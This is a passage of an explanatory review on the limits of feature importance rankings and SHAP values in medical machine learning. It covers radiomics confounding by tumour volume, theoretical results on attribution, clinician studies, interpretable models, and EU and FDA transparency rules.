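The original selection process probably favoured features that follow tumour volume, because it selected for stability as well as predictive value. Tumours vary widely in volume, and readers roughly agree on which ones are large, so these features tend to have a high ICC. Screening by ICC removes unreliable measurements, but it can fill a ranking with different measures of tumour size.

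Putz and Fietkau also point out that the retest has limits, since Welch and colleagues used different software and a different head and neck dataset from the original study. The original study had found that the formula improved on volume alone by 0.01 to 0.03 in three groups of patients. Compactness was only weakly correlated with volume and predicted survival independently of it. The formula therefore measured mostly volume and partly shape, but the retest leaves very little support for the texture features.

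### Checking for volume

Welch and colleagues recommended testing whether a model improves on accepted clinical factors, checking features for hidden dependencies and overlap, and using open-source software. The feature checks are often needed. In *Machine learning helps identifying volume confounding effects*, nearly 30% of the features were strongly correlated with tumour volume.

*A multicenter study on radiomic features from T2-weighted images* (2020) used the scrambled images to test each feature. It calculated the ICC between the feature's values in the original and scrambled images. Here a high ICC is a bad sign for a texture feature, because it means that destroying the texture barely changed the feature's values. The study proposed excluding features that failed this test and also had a correlation above 0.8 with a shape feature.

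Researchers can also check whether a model's predictions, rather than its features, track tumour volume. In *A Machine Learning Challenge for Prognostic Modelling in Head and Neck Cancer* (2021), the predictions of two models that used measured features correlated with tumour volume at 0.79 and 0.85. The correlation was only 0.22 for the best model that used only images, and that model predicted survival better than volume did. Scans can evidently contain useful information beyond size, even if many measured features do not capture it. *Non-invasive Liver Fibrosis Screening on CT Images using Radiomics* (2022) trained separate models on volume alone and found that its full set of features added substantial information.

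Bernatz and colleagues say they followed the safeguards of Welch and colleagues, and they did compare their models with ones that used sex, age and cancer stage. But the top feature of their survival forest, both for all patients and for those who had surgery, was a maximum diameter. Cancer stage reflects tumour size only roughly, so a comparison with a model trained on the diameter alone would have better tested whether the texture features lower in the ranking added anything.

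## What a ranking says about the model's reasoning

Suppose that shuffling aspect ratio lowers a blood-cell classifier's accuracy on held-out cells by 14 percentage points, while shuffling mean blue value lowers it by 3. These numbers show at most that the classifier's accuracy on these cells, as measured by shuffling, depends more on aspect ratio than on mean blue value. A SHAP ranking supports the same kind of conclusion about the classifier's output instead of its accuracy. Different cells, a different importance score or a retrained classifier could reverse the order.

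*xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for importance scores, similarly notes that the scores measure how much a model relies on a feature under one particular intervention, such as shuffling the feature's values or retraining without it. They are not general measures of how strongly the feature is related to the disease.

### What the list leaves out

A ranking does not contain the model's cut-offs. Suppose two models use only a cell's aspect ratio, and one labels the cell "sickle" if the ratio exceeds 1.5, the other if it exceeds 1.8. If no held-out cell has an aspect ratio between 1.5 and 1.8, the models agree on every held-out cell, before and after any shuffle, so their rankings and scores are identical. But the first model would label a new cell with an aspect ratio of 1.6 "sickle", and the second would label it "normal".

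A ranking also omits the direction of each feature's effect. A radiologist who sees mean intensity at the top of a ranking for liver lesions can't tell whether the model treats bright lesions or dark ones as malignant. It might even treat very bright and very dark lesions as malignant and those in between as benign. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a feature's importance from its effect, which is how much and in which direction the prediction changes when the feature's value changes.

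Some features matter only in combination. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, give the simplest case, which looks like this for an invented set of cells with equal numbers in each group:

| | Pale | Dark |
|---|---|---|
| **Small** | Normal | Sickle |
| **Large** | Sickle | Normal |

A model that uses both size and colour classifies every cell correctly. Shuffling size gives about half of the cells the wrong size, so accuracy falls to 50%, and shuffling colour does the same. Both features score 0.50 and look like strong signs of disease. But half of the small cells are sickle cells, and so are half of the large ones, so a haematologist who judged cells by size alone would be right only about half the time.

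A single ranking for all classes can also hide differences between them. The 809 held-out cells in the 2020 sickle-cell study included 499 normal cells and 100 with deformities other than sickling. Suppose shuffling circularity caused 40 new errors, all among the normal cells, and shuffling skewness caused 30, all among the cells with other deformities. Circularity would rank higher, although its 40 errors would affect only 8% of the normal cells, while the 30 from skewness would affect 30% of the cells with other deformities. Computing the score separately for each class would reveal this difference.

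Finally, a global ranking is the same for every patient, so the feature that decided one cell's label may be far down the list.

### Use, information, difference and cause

Readers often move from "the model uses circularity" to claims about the disease. *Feature Importance* (2023), a statistical review, separates a feature's importance in a fitted model from its importance in the process that generated the data, and both of these from causal importance. In medicine it helps to distinguish four claims:

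| Claim about a feature | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The model uses it | Changing its values changes the model's output |
| It carries information about the disease | It improves predictions for new patients |
| It differs in the disease | Its values differ between patients with and without the disease |
| It causes the disease | Changing it, and nothing else, changes who becomes ill |

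A model can use a feature that carries no information about the outcome. Molnar and colleagues trained a boosted model on 20 columns of random numbers to predict another random number. The model overfitted, so its SHAP values showed that it used many of the columns. Permutation importance on test data was about zero for all of them, because none helped with new cases. Both results are correct, because SHAP values measure how much a feature changes the model's output, while permutation importance measures how much the model's prediction error rises when the feature is shuffled.

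A feature can have a positive permutation score without carrying any information about the outcome. Ewald and colleagues construct a model that subtracts one copy of a feature from an identical copy, so its prediction is always 0. The outcome is unrelated to the feature and has a variance of 1, so the mean squared error is 1. Shuffling one copy stops the two from cancelling and raises the error to 3, which gives the feature a score of 2. The model is artificial, but it shows why, when measurements are correlated, it is unsafe to infer from a model's use of a feature that the feature carries information.

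Informative features often get low scores. In the sickle-cell images, colour alone identified many deformed cells, but the best ensemble did not use it. A low score can mean that the model found the same information in other features or failed to learn from this one. Ewald and colleagues imagine a doctor with several biomarkers who wants to know which are associated with a disease, which are strictly necessary for the best prediction, and which could be replaced by others. They point out that the doctor cannot answer more than one of these questions with a single importance score.

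A feature can also appear, by chance, to differ between people with and without the disease. Molnar and colleagues calculate that testing 50 irrelevant features at the usual 5% level gives a 92% chance that at least one appears significant. With 121 irrelevant, independent features, the chance would be 99.8%.

A feature can rank highly without causing the outcome. Sickle cell disease makes red cells long and pointed, so a cell's shape is an excellent predictor of the disease. Molnar and colleagues simulated an outcome with five related features and fitted a linear model that explained 94% of the variation. All five features had weights of nearly the same size, but three of them did not cause the outcome. A ranking from such a model does not show which feature a treatment should target.

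### Why a plausible ranking is weak evidence

Researchers often present a ranking that agrees with medical knowledge as a sign that their model is sound. The agreement is evidence of this only if a flawed model would be less likely to produce it. A sickle-cell classifier with a badly placed cut-off for aspect ratio, for example, would still rank a shape feature first. Suppose 95% of sound sickle-cell classifiers and 80% of flawed ones would do so. If half of all classifiers are sound, a shape feature in first place raises the probability that this one is sound from 50% to only 54%.

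Disagreement is more informative. With the same numbers, the probability falls to 20% if the top-ranked feature is not a shape feature.

The evidence is weaker still if a team computes several rankings and reports the one that makes the most medical sense, because the ranking's agreement with medical knowledge then partly reflects the team's choice. Ewald and colleagues describe a study in which practitioners chose between explanation methods mainly on superficial grounds, including whether the output matched their intuition. Explanations for surprising features are also flexible, as in the sarcoma study by Correra and colleagues.

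### Finding artefacts

A ranking is most useful when it includes a feature that should not be there. In the 2020 sickle-cell study, the decision tree's top twenty included two colour features. This gave anyone planning to use the classifier in another laboratory a good reason to prefer the random forest, although the two models were almost equally accurate. The ranking identified only a risk, because the study did not test the tree on differently stained cells.

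Other artefacts would be harder to find this way. For example, ranking the features in the survival formula that Welch and colleagues retested would not have revealed that grey-level non-uniformity tracked tumour volume. A scanner could also influence a classifier through contrast or entropy, and the ranking would not show that the scanner was responsible.

Averaging over all cases can also hide rare artefacts. Suppose 10 of 1,000 skin photographs contain ink inside the lesion's outline, and the model labels all ten lesions malignant because of it. Shuffling the feature that records the ink moves those ten values to other lesions. At most 20 predictions change, so accuracy falls by at most two percentage points, and the feature may rank far down the list. Examining the cases with the largest SHAP values for each feature would be a better way to find the ink.

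Dilution can also hide an artefact if several colour measurements share its importance. If the held-out smears have the same stain as the training smears, a feature that encodes the stain can look like a useful medical measurement.

Measured features come from the pixels inside the mask, so a mark outside the lesion, such as a label in the corner of an X-ray, cannot affect them unless it disrupts the segmentation. A neural network that receives the whole image can learn to use the label, and a ranking of its deep features would not show which of them encode it.

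### What theorists have proved about SHAP values

The sign of a SHAP value shows whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction for one cell relative to the average. Like a ranking, it doesn't show whether the probability rises or falls as the feature increases. Suppose two models use only aspect ratio, and both average a 30% probability of sickle cell over the reference cells but give 50% to a cell with an aspect ratio of 1.6. The SHAP value for that cell is +0.2 in both, yet around 1.6 the probability may rise with aspect ratio in one model and fall in the other.

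Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version of this. Their theorem covers any scoring method with two properties, both of which SHAP has:

- The scores for a case add up to its prediction minus the average prediction.
- If a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

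A user may want to know whether raising a feature would raise the model's output for a given case. Bilodeau and colleagues show that no method of answering this from the case's feature scores alone is guaranteed to do better than random guessing. Their proof holds the model's behaviour near the case fixed and changes it far away until the average used to compute the score gives any chosen value. Two models can therefore give a feature the same score but respond in opposite ways to a change in it near the case.

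The theorem concerns the worst case, so results on trained models could be better. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, none of them medical, and found that SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods that examine only small changes around a case sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images.

The proof requires models that can form continuous sloping curves, as neural networks can. A forest's output is constant between thresholds, so the theorem as stated does not cover forests. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) gives a result for trees. It defines an explanation as informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other cases that the prediction alone does not rule out. SHAP values fail this test for trees of unlimited depth, because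 such a tree can isolate any finite set of other cells in tiny leaves and change their labels without changing the SHAP values of the cell being explained.

SHAP values become informative when the user knows a limit on the tree's depth, which is a good reason to prefer shallow trees. Knowing the limit helps much less with an ensemble, because a forest of 300 trees, each ten levels deep, is equivalent to a single tree of up to 3,000 levels. Günther and colleagues have not yet measured how much information an explanation carries. They still consider SHAP useful for exploring data and finding bugs.

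Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, object to the order of the scores. One of their examples has four yes/no features, which here become three shape tests and a test of whether the image is in focus. The classifier sends a cell for manual review if the image is in focus and the cell fails exactly one shape test. Consider a cell that passes all four tests. It does not go to review, and it would not go to review if the image were out of focus either. The three shape results settle the matter, but the SHAP values are:

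| Feature | Needed to settle this cell's result? | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the three shape tests | Yes | −0.12 |
| Focus | No | +0.17 |

The irrelevant feature has the largest score even though the arithmetic is correct. SHAP averages over situations in which the shape results are unknown, and in those situations a sharp image makes review more likely. Huang and Marques-Silva instead want an explanation to identify the features that guarantee the result, which is arguably closer to what a clinician means by a reason.

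They prove that such examples exist for any number of features from four upwards, but don't show how often they occur in trained classifiers. A later conference talk by Marques-Silva, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), covers both the flaws in the Shapley values and ways to correct them.

### Which results apply to a global ranking

Bilodeau and colleagues, like Huang and Marques-Silva, studied explanations of single predictions, so their results do not show that a global ranking is in the wrong order. In the review example, focus deserves a high global rank because no cell goes to review without it. Their results also do not cover permutation or impurity importance. The theorem by Caraker and colleagues does concern global rankings, but it addresses whether they persist after retraining.

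Günther and colleagues come closer to covering a ranking, since they extend their result to any finite number of explained cases. If the SHAP values of 809 cells rule out no behaviour on new cells for trees of unlimited depth, neither does their average. This standard is demanding because it requires a user to exclude behaviours with certainty. The ranking may still be evidence that some behaviours are more likely than others.

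A feature with a global SHAP value of zero ranks last, but this does not prove that the model ignores it. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) constructed a model whose data points lie on a ring. One feature has a SHAP value of exactly zero at every point, although the predictions depend on it. This is possible because SHAP also evaluates the model on combinations of values outside the ring, where the model's output can cancel the feature's effect.

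Their remedy is to shuffle every column separately and compute the SHAP values on the resulting cells. A small average for a feature then guarantees that the model's predictions hardly depend on it. Many of the shuffled cells are impossible, like those Hooker and Mentch warn about. Impossible cells distort estimates of how much accuracy depends on a feature, but they are necessary here because the model can depend on a feature in ways that do not show up on real cells.

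### Whether plots fill the gaps

A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes as the software sets one feature to a series of values x in every case:

partial dependence at x = (1/N) Σ f(case i with the feature set to x)

where N is the number of cases and f is the model. The plot supplies the direction and often the cut-off. For the two models with thresholds of 1.5 and 1.8, the curves would jump in different places, as long as the software tried values in between. A plot of SHAP values for the held-out cells would not separate these models, because none of those cells lies in the gap.

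A partial dependence plot can hide a feature's effect when that effect depends on another feature. In a simulation by Molnar and colleagues, raising one feature lowered the outcome by 6 units per step in half of the cases and raised it by 6 in the other half, depending on the value of another feature. The two effects cancelled, so the feature's partial dependence curve was almost flat. A different feature always raised the outcome by 3 units per step. For a model that had learned these rules perfectly, the feature with the flat curve would have a permutation importance four times as high as the feature with the constant effect. A high rank with a flat curve is therefore a useful sign that a feature's effect depends on another feature.

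An individual conditional expectation plot has a separate curve for each case, which makes the cancellation visible. In the simulation, some curves rose and others fell. A plot with two features on its axes can then show which combination is responsible, but this becomes impractical for combinations of three or more features.

Correlated features cause the same problem here as in shuffling, because setting one feature to the same value in every case creates cells that could not exist. Hooker and Mentch found that the individual curves of neural networks differed considerably from the true relationship when two features had a correlation of 0.9. They marked the part of each curve that was realistic given the case's other features, which is a sensible precaution for any such plot.

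The most direct way to explain how the model classified one patient's cell is to run it repeatedly with changed measurements, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. This is easy for a forest when only one feature changes, because the output can change only at a threshold. Testing one value between each pair of neighbouring thresholds therefore finds every possible output. The tests might show that the label changes from "sickle" to "normal" when the aspect ratio falls below 1.43 and everything else stays the same. In a real cell, other measurements would change too, so a more realistic test would redraw the outline slightly shorter, recompute all 121 features and run the classifier again.

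## What clinicians gain from a ranking, and the alternatives

A description of a model can be accurate without helping a clinician make a diagnosis. Only experiments with clinicians can show whether an explanation helps. Many of these experiments measure whether clinicians like the explanation or follow the model's advice, not whether they make better decisions. Most of the experiments that use medical images test heat maps or written text instead of feature rankings.

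### Trust and acceptance

Clinicians generally want explanations. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026), 88% of the 33 physicians surveyed agreed that it is important for AI to explain its diagnosis. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that a SHAP-based report increased their trust in a heartbeat classifier. The heart-care staff in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* also liked SHAP charts, though one said they did not know what a SHAP value is.

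More trust is an improvement only if the prediction is right. Wagner and Schlippe also showed their physicians some false AI diagnoses with explanations, and half of the participants trusted those diagnoses.

Acceptance is a better measure than trust because it records what clinicians do. Researchers often express it as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

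Suppose a surgeon plans to order 2 units of blood, the software recommends 6, and the surgeon then orders 4. The weight of advice is (4 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 0.5. If the patient needed 2 units, the advice made the decision worse, but the weight is still 0.5.

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision behaviour* (Hur et al., 2025) used this measure with 63 surgeons and physicians who made decisions about blood products before surgery. The average weight was 0.50 when they saw only the model's result, 0.61 with a SHAP chart, and 0.73 with a SHAP chart and a written clinical explanation. The explanations made the advice more persuasive, and the written explanation added about as much as the chart. The measure doesn't show whether the decisions improved.

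In another experiment, feature scores did not make an AI's advice more persuasive. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. For some patients the doctors saw the AI's recommended doses, and for others they also saw which features were important to the recommendation. The AI's advice shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 ml per hour without the explanation and 85 with it.

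The doctors rated the explanations at about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and these ratings did not predict how closely the doctors followed the advice. Some commented that the listed variables made no physiological sense. This may partly explain why the two experiments disagree, since Hur and colleagues' most persuasive version put the explanation in clinical terms. There is no agreed correct dose for these patients, so this experiment couldn't measure accuracy either.

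### Effects on accuracy

Experiments with images can measure accuracy because the cases have known diagnoses. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients With Acute Respiratory Failure* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested 457 hospital clinicians on case descriptions with chest X-rays. *Evaluating Clinical Utility of AI and Explanation to Grade Glioma* tested 35 neurosurgeons on brain tumours in MRI scans. Both studies used heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the model's prediction.

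In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. The explanations combined heat maps with similar images from the training data. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested 153 primary care physicians on photographs of skin diseases, with heat maps, similar images or text from a large language model. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) gave 101 radiologists cases with CT or MRI images and a language model's advice, with or without step-by-step reasoning.

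| Study | Explanation | Gain from the AI's answer alone | Gain with the explanation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | Heat map | 2.9 points | 4.4 points |
| *Evaluating Clinical Utility of AI and Explanation to Grade Glioma* | Heat map | 5.2 points | 6.0 points |
| Nicolson and colleagues | Similar images and heat map | Error 7.8 days lower | Error 9.2 days lower |
| Xu and colleagues | Text from a language model | 25.8 points | 17.7 points |
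| Spitzer and colleagues | Step-by-step text | 5.0 points | 12.2 points |

Clinicians usually got most of the benefit from the model's answer. Heat maps and similar images added little, and the gains for the neurosurgeons and the ultrasound clinicians were not statistically significant. The primary care physicians did best with no explanation, although that difference was not significant either.

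Step-by-step text is the exception, with an advantage of 7.2 points over the plain answer (P = 0.040). Part of this advantage could come from the advice being correct more often, in 16 of the 20 cases compared with 15 for the plain answer. After Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for differences between the radiologists, the advantage was 7.0 points and no longer significant (P = 0.081).

Averages also hide large differences between clinicians. In the ultrasound study, one participant's rate of agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% when explanations were added, and another's fell from 97% to 69%. The model's average error was 9.4 days, lower than the clinicians' average error with explanations, so they would have done better by always accepting its estimate.

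Explanations would be most valuable if they helped clinicians reject wrong advice, but there is little evidence that they do. Jabbour and colleagues gave some participants predictions from a biased model. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, but the difference was not significant. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), physicians paid more attention to unsafe recommendations than to safe ones, but not noticeably more to the accompanying explanations.

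Xu and colleagues found that wrong advice barely changed their physicians' accuracy, and concluded that the physicians resisted it. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

The same study also tested 623 members of the public, who had to tell melanomas from harmless moles. When the AI was right, its prediction raised accuracy by 13.4 points with a text explanation and 8.6 without one. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1 points with the text and 14.6 without it. If these effects stayed the same for other models, adding the text would improve average accuracy if the AI was right in more than about 58% of cases, though it would still make people less accurate when the AI was wrong.

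None of these five experiments tested a ranking of measured features. *Automatic segmentation model and machine learning model grounded in ultrasound radiomics* comes closer because its model uses measured features to assess masses near the ovaries. With the model's help, the average AUC of less-experienced radiologists rose from 0.893 to 0.941. The study also presents a SHAP ranking, but it compared radiologists' performance with and without the model, so the gain can't be credited to the ranking.

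A global ranking cannot help clinicians catch a particular error, because it is the same for every patient. A local ranking might, but the feature-score experiments by Hur and colleagues and Nagendran and colleagues did not measure accuracy.

### Validation instead of explanation

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that explanations of single predictions give clinicians false reassurance. A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a prediction but not which features in those parts mattered, and viewers tend to assume they were the ones a doctor would look for. They recommend testing models thoroughly on data from inside and outside the hospital where they were developed. They still consider explanations useful for troubleshooting and auditing a model as a whole.

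Local feature rankings can give false reassurance too. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which the UK's medical device regulator and its expert group examined models that predict heart attacks from synthetic patient records. In one case, a neural network classified a low-risk patient as high-risk with 97% confidence. The local explanation listed an age above 75, atrial fibrillation, kidney disease and a previous stroke. All are medically sound reasons for concern, so the list gave a clinician no sign that the prediction was wrong.

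The best reply to Ghassemi and colleagues is that validation can miss problems that examining the features would reveal. The survival formula that Welch and colleagues retested had passed validation on new patients, but that validation did not show that tumour volume alone would predict survival nearly as well. A model can also pass validation at three hospitals and fail at a fourth that uses a different stain, and a high rank for a colour feature would be a useful warning of this.

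These are reasons for developers and auditors to compute rankings. They are much weaker reasons to show one to a clinician beside each diagnosis.

### Explanation for checking and discovery

*Interpretable detection of left ventricular hypertrophy using commercial ECG features* argues that a global SHAP ranking lets clinicians check whether a model's logic agrees with medical knowledge, and that local SHAP values can guide follow-up tests. The regulators and clinicians in the UK workshops also wanted to know which features a model relied on.

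A surprising feature helps clinicians check a classifier only if they take it seriously and can tell whether it reflects a fault or a discovery. The intensive care doctors who saw physiologically odd variables could not tell from the list alone.

Using a ranking for discovery has the same difficulty. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, SHAP values highlighted eating frequency and snacking, which standard scores for predicting remission usually omit. The study describes such patterns as hypotheses that are specific to its model and may change with the sample. Using a ranking to generate hypotheses is sensible, as long as someone then tests them on other patients.

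### Using a readable model instead

Cynthia Rudin (2019), in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead*, argues for using models that people can read directly instead of opaque models, with or without an explanation. An explanation that matched the opaque model perfectly could replace it, and any other explanation is wrong somewhere, without the user knowing where. Rudin also argues that when the inputs are meaningful measurements, readable models are often about as accurate as opaque ones. Many different models can fit such data equally well, so at least one of them is likely to be simple.

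The argument about mismatch applies best to explanations that imitate a model, such as LIME. Permutation importance doesn't reproduce any predictions. It can be a correct answer to a narrow question, and its main weakness is how much it leaves out. Rudin's claim about accuracy matters more here because it can be tested on the sickle-cell data.

Petrović and colleagues trained a single decision tree and a gradient boosting classifier on the same fifteen features in 2020, and published the results for all 809 held-out cells:

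| Result | Single tree | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|
| F1-score | 92.55% | 93.50% |
| All cells classified correctly | 751 of 809 | 757 of 809 |
| Normal cells found | 490 of 499 | 488 of 499 |
| Sickle cells found | 197 of 210 | 194 of 210 |
| Other deformed cells found | 64 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
| Deformed cells called normal | 34 | 28 |

The readable model classified six fewer cells correctly than the ensemble. It found slightly more sickle cells but clearly fewer of the other deformities, and it made six more of the errors described in the study as most dangerous. These figures support Rudin's argument for a laboratory that only wants to count sickle cells, but the ensemble has a small advantage for one that needs to find every deformed cell.

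The comparison does not show how the tree would perform on outside data. In the group's later test on new cells, the F1-score of gradient boosting fell by about six points. That test did not include the tree, so the one-point gap may not hold on new data.

It is also unclear whether the tree is small enough to read, because the study does not report how many leaves it has. For the tree trained on all 121 features, the best settings required at least ten training cells in each leaf and set no limit on depth. With 1,886 training cells, that allows up to 188 leaves. The real number is probably much lower, because the algorithm stops splitting a group once all its cells belong to one class. Even a tree with 60 leaves would be tedious to check, though the path of a single cell would still be easy to read.

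The tree's fifteen features came from the random forest's ranking, and they gave better results than the top twenty features from the tree's own ranking, which produced an F1-score of 92.37%. The difference is tiny, but it suggests a compromise in which researchers use an opaque model to find good features and then give clinicians a readable one.

Readable models don't always come so close. In the UK workshops, the readable model was a logistic regression, which predicts risk from a weighted sum of the inputs. Of every 100 patients it flagged as high risk, about 46 were, compared with 83 for a random forest. The forest also found more of the high-risk patients (83% against 78%). The neural network, which the group considered the most complex of the three, did worse than the logistic regression on most measures, so greater complexity did not always improve performance. The regulators leaned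 towards simpler models if they perform comparably, which seems the right condition. Here the forest performed much better, at least on synthetic records.

### Additive models

An additive model is another kind of readable model. It gives each feature its own curve and adds up the values:

log-odds = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here b is a starting value and fⱼ is the curve for feature j. In logistic regression, every curve is a straight line. More flexible versions allow bends and steps.

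In an invented model for sickle cells, each feature has a curve that gives the amount to add to a starting value of −2.0. For one cell, an aspect ratio of 1.6 adds 2.5, a circularity of 0.70 adds 0.8, and the mean blue value subtracts 0.3. The total is 1.0, which corresponds to a probability of 73%. If the aspect ratio were 1.3 and its curve added only 0.4, the total would be −1.1 and the probability 25%. The curve shows the direction of the effect and the values at which it changes quickly, both of which a ranking omits.

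The same numbers explain the prediction. *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* (2026) notes that different attribution methods give the same result for additive models. This holds when the methods measure contributions from the same reference point and on the scale on which the curves add up, here log-odds.

An additive model can be a large ensemble. An explainable boosting machine trains many small trees in sequence, but each tree uses only one feature. The trees for aspect ratio add up to a single curve, as do the trees for circularity. The model can contain thousands of trees and still be readable, because its trees don't combine features, which is what makes an ordinary boosted ensemble hard to follow.

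That restriction is also the main weakness. If size and colour identified sickle cells only in combination, both curves would be flat and the model would do no better than chance. Some versions add terms for selected pairs of features, each of which a person can read as a coloured grid.

If an additive model includes both circularity and its duplicate, shape, the training algorithm could raise one curve and lower the other without changing any prediction. A reader who looked at only one curve could then draw the wrong conclusion. Removing duplicates before training is therefore as useful for an additive model as for a ranking, and it also leaves fewer than 121 curves to read.

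Radiomics already uses additive models widely, often as a nomogram, a chart on which each feature contributes points and the total gives the risk. The ultrasound model for masses near the ovaries is presented as a nomogram, but its top-ranked feature is the maximal correlation coefficient of the co-occurrence matrix, whose formula involves the second-largest eigenvalue of another matrix. A radiologist could add up the points without knowing what that feature looks like in an image, so the additive form alone does not make the model understandable.

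Even the weights of a readable model can give a misleading ranking. In the UK workshops, age ranked first in the random forest and second in the neural network, but was missing from the logistic regression's top five. The regression's list ranked features by odds ratio, the factor by which the odds change when a feature increases by one unit. If the unit is a year, an odds ratio of 1.08 looks negligible next to 3.95 for atrial fibrillation, but over 30 years it multiplies the odds by about ten.

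The regulators took the differences between the lists as a reason to assess several models before choosing one. This is good advice, but some of the differences may have come from the scores, because the comparison used a different one for each model (odds ratios, impurity importance and permutation importance). The forest's list, for example, included weight and two blood pressure measurements, and impurity importance tends to favour continuous features like these over yes/no ones.

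### What regulators ask makers to tell users

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known limitations, and the human oversight it needs. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". The Act does not prescribe SHAP values, feature rankings or any other method. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, a comparison of explanation methods with ten clinicians, describes the Act more specifically than its wording supports, as requiring any AI system in clinical practice to explain its reasoning to users.

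Medical AI generally counts as high-risk if it is, or is part of, a medical device that needs an outside assessment under EU law. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

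In the United States, some software that advises clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device if the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so adding a feature ranking would not exempt an image classifier from Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversight.

The FDA's main advice on what to tell users is in non-binding guidance. In principles published in June 2024, the FDA and the Canadian and UK regulators ask makers to communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommends that labelling describe the device's inputs and outputs, performance, known limitations and use of AI.

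A global ranking could supply part of the required information about a device's logic in either jurisdiction, particularly if the maker states which importance score and data it used, but the ranking would not meet the requirements by itself. A laboratory that received only the ranking for a sickle-cell classifier would not know how often the classifier misses deformed cells, which microscopes and stains the maker tested, or when a specialist should overrule the classifier.
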